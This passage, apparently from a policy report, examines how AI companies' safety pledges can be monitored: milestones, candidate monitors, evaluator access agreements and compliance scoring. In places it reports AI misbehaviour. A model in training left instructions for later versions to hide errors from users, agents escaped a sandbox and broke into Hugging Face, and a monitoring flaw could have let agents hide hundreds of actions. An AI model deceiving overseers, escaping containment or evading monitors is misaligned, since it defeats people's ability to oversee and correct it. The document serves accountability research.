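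The dates are also in an odd order. Auditors start work by 31 December, a month before the companies must have the standards they would be audited against. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by 31 January, the same day the standards are due. A committee that met in mid-January could therefore review compliance before its company had any minimum standards, and almost certainly before the auditor had reported. A second meeting in the summer, with the auditor's report on the agenda, would test the fourth layer better.

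Several deliverables are also smaller than the promises behind them. The companies promised independent assessments in September, but by 31 December they only have to hire an assessor. They also promised a committee that makes sure problems are fixed, and they aim to hold one meeting of it by 31 January. Starting small is reasonable when companies have only four weeks' notice, as long as later milestones cover the rest. Reuters describes the December dates as covering "some control milestones", so there may be others.

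### Whether the minimum internal standards could serve as a floor

The promise of "minimum internal standards for internal controls" looks more like a floor than anything else in the accord, but the word "internal" suggests that each company writes its own standards. Sputnik's headline, *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), could lead a reader to expect one set of rules for the industry. Head Topics describes the standards as a "uniform baseline" for all the companies, but nothing in the quoted parts of the White House statement supports that.

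Common standards could still emerge. Business Standard reports that under the accord the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. But the companies would then set the minimum themselves, and the most reluctant of the six would have considerable influence over it. No outside body is responsible for judging whether the standards are high enough. The Cato Institute, which broadly supports the accord, asks which agency or document would determine whether a company's controls are "robust", and the same question applies to the minimum standards.

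Even a standard that a company writes for itself can become a baseline. The monitor needs a dated copy, and the company has to promise not to weaken it. The December statement, as reported, requires neither. Company A could do both with a short addition:

> Company A will send the monitor the full text of its minimum internal standards on 31 January 2027. It will not remove or weaken any requirement in that text unless it has given the monitor 60 days' notice, with reasons, and the monitor has agreed in writing that the change does not reduce safety.

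Like any promise about a written policy, this would not guarantee results, and it would give the company a reason to write modest standards in January. The monitor can reduce that temptation by comparing the six texts and publishing a list of requirements that some companies have and others lack.

### The case for and against the accord

The Cato Institute argues that the accord's flexibility lets the government and the industry adapt as AI changes, and that letting companies pick their own auditors avoids the usual problems of government licensing. An audit may reveal a flaw in the process before it causes harm. If harm occurs, the records could help a court tell recklessness from an accident. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology.

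Supporters also say that the accord has more force than the word "voluntary" suggests, because the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to act against a company that breaks a public promise. Such a case would be hard to make over a missed milestone that companies only aim to meet.

The accord could also lead to legislation. Its signatories accepted that it may in time "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The National Law Review suggests that the accord may matter more as a model for regulation than as regulation. A duty to have effective controls and outside testing may stay useful for longer than detailed technical rules.

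Critics focus on what the signatories left out. The National Law Review points out that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence and no duty to publish their findings. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Directors have no instructions on what to do if an auditor reports a serious problem, and the public may have to take the company's word that it passed.

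The Cato Institute worries instead that the accord does not limit the government. Officials could, for example, use export controls to punish a company without showing that it broke a defined rule. The accord also does not cover new developers that never signed it, and smaller companies had no say in a text that may become the industry standard.

The December dates resolve one of these criticisms, because observers can now tell when a company is late. The more serious criticism, about who sees the results, remains. Supporters rely on auditors to make self-regulation credible, but under the accord the audit reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Also sending each report to the monitor would make the supporters' case much stronger, and companies would still be free to choose their auditors and methods.

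### What happened to the Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that 12 companies had published one by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Twenty companies had signed by then, 16 at the Seoul summit and four later.

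So at least eight of the 20 missed the deadline and still had not complied about ten months later. Six of the eight were original signatories. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists five of them: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The sixth is the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

At most 12 companies published their frameworks on time. The exact number depends on when each company first published, and those dates are easy to lose track of because companies replace their frameworks. By December 2025, Anthropic's was at version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's at version 3.0. A monitor that logged each document on arrival would have had the exact number on the day of the summit.

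The deadline does not explain all 12 frameworks either. Companies began publishing such frameworks in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, so some signatories were promising something they had already done. The deadline may have prompted others, because it gave them a public occasion to publish and they would have been embarrassed to arrive in Paris without a framework.

Publishing a framework was also only part of the promise, which included thresholds for severe risks and a duty to stop if risks could not be kept below them. METR recorded which frameworks contain the matching elements:

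| Element | Frameworks that have it (of 12) | Frameworks that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Only six of the 20 signatories have all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair to the others, because METR looked for thresholds defined by what a model can do, and the Seoul text lets companies define them in other ways. Even so, a count of published documents clearly overstates how far companies kept the promise.

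Under the Seoul milestone, each company knew what it had to deliver and by when. The deadline was tied to a summit, so it would have moved if the hosts had postponed the event. The milestone included no monitor and no stated response to delay, and no one had the job of writing to companies that had published nothing by the deadline.

California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now legally requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

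### Comparing the possible monitors

A monitor needs independence from the companies it checks, enough expertise to judge their work, access to the evidence, and some power to act on what it finds. The candidates differ widely in how well they meet these requirements.

| Monitor | Independence | Expertise | Access | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House task force | Doubtful, since it also promotes US leadership in AI | Partly borrowed from advisers | What companies agree to show | Considerable, but undefined |
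| National AI institute | Good towards companies, less so towards its own government | High | By agreement with each company | Mostly publication |
| EU AI Office | Good towards companies | Moderate to high | Backed by law | Backed by law |
| OECD | Good, but it does not judge companies | Moderate | Companies' own answers | Publication |
| Industry standards body | Weak unless outsiders run it | High | Potentially the best | Depends on its rules |
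| Civil-society tracker | Usually the best | Varies | Public documents | Publicity |

Independence is the main difficulty with the White House task force. Trump announced it on 4 October as the "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its task is to coordinate federal work so that the United States stays ahead in AI, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* reports. A body with that task may be reluctant to announce that a leading American company has missed a safety deadline, and it would also be judging a timetable it had negotiated.

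The task force's own work also needs checking. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which predates the accord and concerned a different framework, argued that the public must be able to oversee the government when it reviews frontier models. That argument applies here too. If the task force says that all six companies met their dates, outsiders should be able to see what it relied on.

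An industry body has a similar conflict of interest. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) summarises CNN's reporting that by September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Such a body could hire people who understand the newest models, and companies might show it things they would not show a government.

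But FINRA has support that a voluntary AI body would lack. American law requires most brokers to join it, and a federal agency supervises it. If AI companies could leave at will, the body would find it hard to rule against a large member that also paid a large share of its budget. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman all published plans that summer favouring independent testing and a US-led body, but disagreed about Washington's role. That role would largely determine whether the body could act against a member.

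Musk has suggested that companies, including three or four of the leading Chinese ones, test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. Few developers would want to hand an unreleased model to a competitor.

National institutes have technical staff and no models to sell, but their access depends on the companies' goodwill. The UK's AI Security Institute has faced this problem twice, over the access developers promised at Bletchley and over OpenAI's restriction on reading Astra's full reasoning. An institute could monitor a pledge well if the companies granted it access in the pledge, on terms they could not later narrow on their own.

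The EU AI Office is the only candidate with legal power both to obtain evidence and to act on it. It can demand documents and evaluate models, and the European Commission can impose fines. These powers apply whether or not a company signs the Code of Practice, but they cover only duties under the AI Act, not promises made in Washington or Paris. Drafters can still ask companies to give the pledge's monitor the same documents they already owe the Office. That would save companies work, and a company would take a serious risk if it told the two bodies different things.

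The OECD has a narrower role, running the reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023 for developers of advanced AI. Developers answer a common set of questions about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but the answers are self-reported. As a monitor, the OECD could reliably report who had answered and when, but it would need a different mandate and different staff to report whether the answers were true.

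Civil-society trackers can already check some commitments without inside access. METR needed only public documents to count the Seoul frameworks, and a tracker could check on 1 January 2027 whether each of the six companies had announced its process for internal controls. The tracker could not tell whether the process was any good. Trackers also choose what they follow, and may stop when their funding ends.

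Finding a fault also doesn't guarantee that the company will fix it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she listed were measurement standards, ways to tell the right people about a failed check, an obligation to fix the problem, and a clear division of responsibilities.

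Few pledges will get a monitor with all four qualities, so it makes sense to divide the work. A tracker can check whatever companies must publish. An institute or outside evaluator can judge confidential evidence, and a government can respond when a company refuses to cooperate. One named body still has to keep the list of milestones and announce the result on each due date, or each may assume that another is doing it.

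The task force is the obvious body to keep that list for the White House Accord, but it may not last long enough. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for its work, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It also expects a report in that time from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. That window closes on 12 February 2027, 12 days after the last announced milestone. An auditor hired at the end of December is unlikely to have finished a first assessment by then. The administration can extend the task force or hand its list to another body, but it would need to do so before the auditors start to report.

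## Giving the monitor access to evidence

The White House Accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator, so its six signatories must decide what these outsiders may read, test and publish. Any developer that promises independent checks faces the same decision. Its choice largely determines which of its commitments anyone else can verify.

### What each level of access can show

The table runs from the least access to the most. A checkpoint is a copy of a model that the developer saves partway through training.

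| Access | A commitment the monitor can verify | A commitment it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | To publish a safety framework by a given date | To follow that framework |
| Answers to questions | To have outside organisations test a model before release (the monitor can ask them) | To act on what the testers find |
| Tests on a finished model | To keep harmful answers on a fixed test below a stated rate | To assess the model during training |
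| Internal records and training checkpoints | Not to reward a model for the content of its chain of thought | To let staff raise safety concerns without retaliation |
| Continuing presence inside the company | To run a safeguard every day, not just during audits | To deploy no model that conceals harmful aims |

Answers are most useful when the monitor can check them with outside parties. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers. A monitor could ask each of them what it tested and when. Documents can also support the answers. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Because METR had seen both versions, it could tell the public that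 the redactions were justified on balance.

A monitor that tests a finished model relies less on the company's word, but learns little about how the model came to behave as it does. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that in July 2026 the organisation found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (secretly working against its developers) than the models it used for comparison. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has separately published findings that, during training, the same model began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. The two findings are compatible, since Apollo was comparing one model with others. But a monitor that could test only the finished model could not have found out when the behaviour began.

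Training records can also show whether a good test result can be trusted. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, gives the example of a test for whether a model resists shutdown. He argues in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* that only training data and evaluation logs can show whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test.

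Even investigators working on site at a company cannot verify everything. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt described as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also acknowledged that there are no good methods yet for overseeing many agents that work together, a problem that more days on site would not have solved, although they would have helped with the volume of material.

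### The September promises and Anthropic's terms

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on frontier developers to give such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to this. Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

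A commitment to "employee-like access" is hard to check because a training engineer, a lawyer and a receptionist are all employees but can open very different files. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that independent auditing would remain "company-controlled" until companies had settled and published their measures.

Anthropic made the phrase more specific on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. A monitor can therefore compare METR's access with that of the risk assessment teams, and if those teams can open a file that METR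 cannot, Anthropic should be able to explain why.

METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe what kind of information it removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. The architecture exception could matter for a promise about readable reasoning, because METR might find that a new design makes a model harder to oversee but be unable to describe that design.

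Not all of Anthropic's evaluators have these rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers:

- At the lowest, evaluators such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
- In the middle, evaluators receive more information and can publish without permission.
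- At the highest, where METR is so far the only evaluator, access is close to that of an employee.

The arrangement has had a mixed reception. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Anthropic had compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams, rotating staff and a process practiced for decades. Six people can investigate a few questions well, so they need to state in their reports which areas they did not cover. The blogger thezvi judges that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully delivered on the promise, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

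METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment and one on automated research. It was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before October, so these reviews alone do not show what the new access adds.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research and METR test frontier models for dangerous behaviour, Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how models behave, and Goodfire builds interpretability tools. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

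| Assessor | Scope | Time and staff | Materials | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, six people | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and code, monitoring records, approved staff | Two public reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
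| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with staff whom OpenAI approves | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, transcripts, safety documents | A report, after redaction, without results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | How models work internally during training, to find and correct faults | Not reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work progresses |

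Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the broadest assessment, which covers four questions: whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether overseers could detect the reasoning behind it. The materials include reinforcement learning runs with the model's reasoning and rewards, so Apollo can examine directly what the training encouraged. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to conceal data merely because it is unfavourable.

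METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this is "less expansive" than METR's own proposal. In October, METR had said that evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second, broader assessment that would examine OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

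The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are the most useful to a drafter, because they include a way to handle disagreements. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

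Goodfire's agreement is the least like an audit. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. That may well make the models safer, but outsiders will learn little from it about whether OpenAI has kept a promise.

### Redaction and attestation

OpenAI's publication terms have become less restrictive over the past year. When METR (2025) reviewed the company's experiments on an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, a nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to test its system for monitoring AI agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws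 in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions.

Apollo has a better position. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also has what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it explain how each redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Readers can then tell that a heavily redacted report is incomplete, although they still can't see the missing evidence.

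The terms for conversations with employees are stricter. Apollo cannot publish information from those conversations unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to the passages thezvi quotes.

Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test before colleagues started using a new model. Apollo could ask OpenAI for an attestation or check the logs for the test. If OpenAI declined to give one and the logs were outside the agreed scope, readers might learn that there was something Apollo could not confirm, but not what it was.

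The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong or repeat rumours, and a company is more clearly responsible for a statement it has formally confirmed. But when assessors request attestation, OpenAI learns what they have heard, and on a small team that may be enough to identify who told them. A drafter could reduce this risk by letting assessors publish a statement, marked as unconfirmed, if two employees have made it separately.

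OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI has to be involved before the conversation becomes substantive, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

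### Whether the agreements fall short of Altman's promise

On present evidence, OpenAI has not given its assessors "employee-like access". Transluce, which signed one of the agreements, says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. *Mother Jones*, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, makes similar criticisms. Its account therefore needs checking, but the assessors' own announcements support much of it.

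thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is a more serious gap for anyone monitoring a pledge. Apollo might find no sign of subversion in a model even if staff had ignored half of OpenAI's safety framework.

Apollo and OpenAI already disagree about how much access OpenAI has given Apollo. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had limited the pilot to "one part of one model's training". The Arabic news site Elbadil reports that a technical employee at OpenAI known as roon replied that this part was the complete training run of a frontier model. The two accounts conflict on whether Apollo can see a whole run, but both describe access to only one model. Apollo would struggle to answer its question about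 internal use with training records alone. Researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching any definitive result.

OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. It told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Some evidence supports that expectation. Companies used to bring in outsiders mainly at the end of development, whereas these assessors will see training data and unreleased models. Apollo can disclose redactions in a way that METR and Redwood Research could not in the summer. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

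The lack of standards is a weaker excuse than it sounds, because Anthropic had announced its terms for METR a month earlier and OpenAI could have copied or improved on them. OpenAI's announcement linked the agreements to the White House Accord and, according to thezvi, did not mention Altman's promise. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, which asks for independent assessment of a company's controls, but still fall short of what Altman offered.

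Former employees have been harsher. Mikita Balesni recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already committed publicly, and nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to withdraw quietly.

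The follow-up with Transluce should help show who is right. If its assessors can read internal messages and choose whom they interview, the November agreements will look like a first step. If the restrictions stay the same, Korbak's description will be hard to dispute. OpenAI has not committed to a date for employee-like access, so there is no deadline yet for judging whether it is late.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

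Employees may avoid assessors even when they are allowed to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked closely with the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical point of contact for two of those outsiders. Two of the three employees linked the dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI denies that safety concerns played a part and cites mishandled information.

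The public evidence doesn't show which account is correct. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees, because colleagues who don't know exactly what the three disclosed can't tell what is safe to say. A company can reduce this uncertainty by writing down what staff may tell an assessor and promising not to discipline anyone who follows those rules. This would also protect the company, since an employee who shared something the rules clearly prohibited could not claim to have misunderstood.

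### Who pays the assessors, and how few there are

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR says it took no payment for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Transluce and its staff are not accepting payment for their pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

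An assessor that works for free has to find money elsewhere, which limits how many people it can send. The monitor of a pledge could instead collect fees from every signatory and pay the assessors itself. Companies would then fund the assessments, but none of them could reward an assessor for a favourable report.

An assessor can also depend on a developer for more than money. An assessor that needs the developer's permission to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and so does one that the developer might buy. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

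The small size of the field makes this worse. METR works inside Anthropic, investigated OpenAI's agents and will now assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo has tested models from OpenAI and Meta, and its pilot builds on joint research with OpenAI into training meant to prevent scheming, so it may have to judge methods it helped OpenAI study. These organisations have some bargaining power because they would be hard for a developer to replace, but if they left over poor terms, they would lose access to one of the few companies they exist to study.

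Developers also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, according to Reuters. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels and keeps the most restricted information siloed even from its own staff. This lets one organisation work with competitors. However, staff who know one developer well may be unable to compare notes with colleagues who know another, and a pledge with several signatories needs such comparisons.

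### Grading audits by the assurance they give

An "independent audit" could mean anything from an afternoon spent reading documents to a year spent inside a company. Researchers have proposed scales that would show how thorough an audit was. One from 2026 defines four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that would hold up even if someone tried to deceive the auditor.

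Another proposal from the same year defines several levels of access for evaluators. The deepest level gives them access to a model's internal workings and comprehensive information about the model. The proposal suggests this level for models with a sudden jump in capability, or when the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation results.

The Apollo and Transluce pilots would rank near the bottom of the four-level scale on duration because both have an end date. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is closer to the top because it is supposed to continue, but nobody has yet shown that it would expose a developer determined to hide something.

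Such a scale is useful only if assessors report their conditions honestly and in the same format. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions for evaluators, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. A pledge could require every assessor to document its conditions using the same standard.

### Terms to settle before an assessment begins

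The disputes at OpenAI are largely about terms that Altman's promise left open. Before an assessment starts, the company and the assessor should agree on the following in writing, and give the monitor a copy:

- which commitments the assessor will check, for which models and over what period
- which records, checkpoints and internal messages it can see, and how many days the company has to answer a request for more
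- who selects the assessor's staff, and on what grounds the company can reject someone
- which employees the assessor can interview in private, and how the company will protect them
- what the company may redact, who settles disputes, and whether the assessor can describe what is missing
- when the assessor may publish what employees say without the company's attestation
- who receives the unredacted report, which should include someone outside the company
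- who pays, and what other work, shares or offers connect the company and the assessor
- when the assessor can return to verify repairs, and what it may publish if the company ends the work early

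## Scoring whether commitments were kept

Monitors still have to judge the evidence they collect, and they can reach very different verdicts on the same company. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft 73% when they compared companies' disclosures up to the end of 2024 with the White House commitments, while AI Lab Watch (2025) gave it 3% in July 2025. The scores differ because the two scorers asked different questions, counted different evidence and weighted it differently, not because either made a mistake.

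### From a commitment to a verdict

The scorer first splits each commitment into indicators, which are questions with a definite answer. One sentence in the seventh White House commitment contains several promises, so Wang and colleagues turned it into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They then wrote a test for each question. Only Google and Inflection passed the first test, which requires that a company identify a trust and safety team and that its documents indicate the team has adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

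The scorer also needs a rule for which sources count as evidence and how to treat missing information. Wang and colleagues counted only what a company had deliberately published about itself, and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company controls its own score through what it discloses. But under this rule, a well-documented news story about a broken promise could not lower a company's score.

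The researchers judged every company on evidence up to the same cut-off date, 31 December 2024. They collected each company's main documents, ran a scripted web search for every combination of company and indicator, and checked the results themselves. They published the script and the sources so that others can repeat the search.

More than one person should score each indicator, because people can read a vague commitment differently. The two scorers in this study at first agreed on about three-quarters of the answers. If each answered yes about 53% of the time, which was the final rate, they would have agreed on about half the answers by chance, so their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The whole team then discussed every disagreement and settled on a score, which probably made the final scores more reliable than the first ones.

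The scorer should then show the company the draft and give it a fixed time to reply, because scorers miss things. Wang and colleagues note that companies often take documents down or bury them deep in their websites. A company can help by publishing a page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done, as Anthropic does. The scorer should publish every reply but change a score only if the company supplies evidence, because companies can judge themselves generously. Meta, for example, claimed that publishing details of its models fulfilled its promise to share information. The researchers gave no credit for that because they counted only information that a company shared beyond what it had made public.

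The last step is to combine the answers. The simplest method, which this study used, is to report the share of indicators that a company met.

### What the White House study found

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple lowest, meeting four (13%). Every company reported what its models can do, which is information companies also use to market them. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

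Wang and colleagues give two average scores for protecting model weights, 17% and 22.9%, and either would be the lowest for any commitment. The averages differ because of Palantir. The text lists it among 11 companies that scored zero, which fits the lower average, but the table of scores gives it full marks, which fits the higher one. The scorers gave companies credit by default for commitments that did not apply to them, and one guess is that they treated Palantir this way at one stage.

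A low score here does not necessarily mean that a company's security is weak. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so companies can evidently disclose something about their defences.

Companies that signed earlier generally scored higher:

| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13% |

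Apple had only about five months before the cut-off. The first two groups had more than 15 months, so the extra time probably explains little of the gap between them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

The effect of signing date is also hard to separate from that of Frontier Model Forum membership, because six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 were members and no later signatory was. Members averaged 74% and non-members 41%. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the forum, scored 37%, much like the later signatories. Inflection is only one case, but its score suggests that signing date matters less than the kind of company that signed early.

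The scorers also accepted membership itself as evidence for two indicators on sharing information, which raised members' scores. Without those two indicators, the gap between members and non-members narrows only from 34 points to about 30, so most of the gap has other causes.

The study's main limitation is that it scores public disclosure, which can differ from conduct. A company may do careful work and publish nothing, or publish a policy that its staff ignore. The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed anything, because the study doesn't compare them with what the companies were doing before they signed. The evidence is now almost two years old, so the scores are best treated as a record of what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024.

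### When there is no evidence

Take ten yes-or-no indicators. A company meets five, fails two, and has published nothing about the other three. Its score depends on what the scorer does with the silence:

- **Silence counts as failure:** 5 out of 10, or 50%.
- **The scorer excludes silent indicators:** 5 out of 7, or 71%.
- **The true value:** between 5 out of 10 (if the company fails all three) and 8 out of 10 (if it meets all three), so between 50% and 80%.

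The 71% is a reasonable estimate only if the three indicators with no published evidence resemble the other seven. That is doubtful, because companies are more likely to publish good news than bad. The 50% is the lowest value consistent with the evidence, but readers may mistake it for the most likely value.

Wang and colleagues counted silence as failure. They also published a reason for every score, which makes it possible to separate evidence that fell short from no evidence at all. For three of the companies, the results are as follows:

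| | Met | Evidence fell short | No relevant evidence | Score if silence is failure | Score if silence is excluded | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | 11 | 9 | 10 | 37% | 55% | 37–70% |
| Amazon | 20 | 4 | 6 | 67% | 83% | 67–87% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 86% | 80–87% |

Anthropic scores 13 points higher than Amazon if the scorer counts a company's silence on a commitment as failure, but only about 2 points higher if the scorer excludes those commitments. The ranges of their possible scores also overlap. The study therefore shows that Anthropic disclosed more than Amazon, but not that it kept more of its commitments.

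Even these ranges may be too narrow, because a company can keep a commitment without publishing enough evidence to show it. Adobe said publicly that it red-teams its image generator. It scored zero for internal red-teaming because it was unclear which risks the testing covered, though Adobe may have tested for the right ones.

Counting silence as failure gives companies a reason to publish, and a company that did the work can often correct its score with little effort. But only one of the eight White House commitments was a promise to report publicly. For the other seven, the rule penalises companies for withholding information they never promised to publish, and in the case of security they may have been right to withhold it. Excluding the commitments on which a company is silent creates a worse incentive, because a company that published one flattering document and nothing else would score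 100%.

When a company has given no evidence that it kept a commitment, the score depends on what it promised. If it promised to publish a report and no report exists, it has broken the promise. If it promised to test its models and has said nothing, the verdict is "unknown", although an assessor working inside the company might be able to find out. If the commitment also requires the company to send evidence by a given date, the company breaches it by sending nothing by then, whether or not it did the testing.

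Expert reviewers also have difficulty grading companies when information is missing. The panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded how DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) treat whistleblowers. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted no reported cases of retaliation. The absence of reports is weak evidence of good treatment when a company has no known channel for raising concerns.

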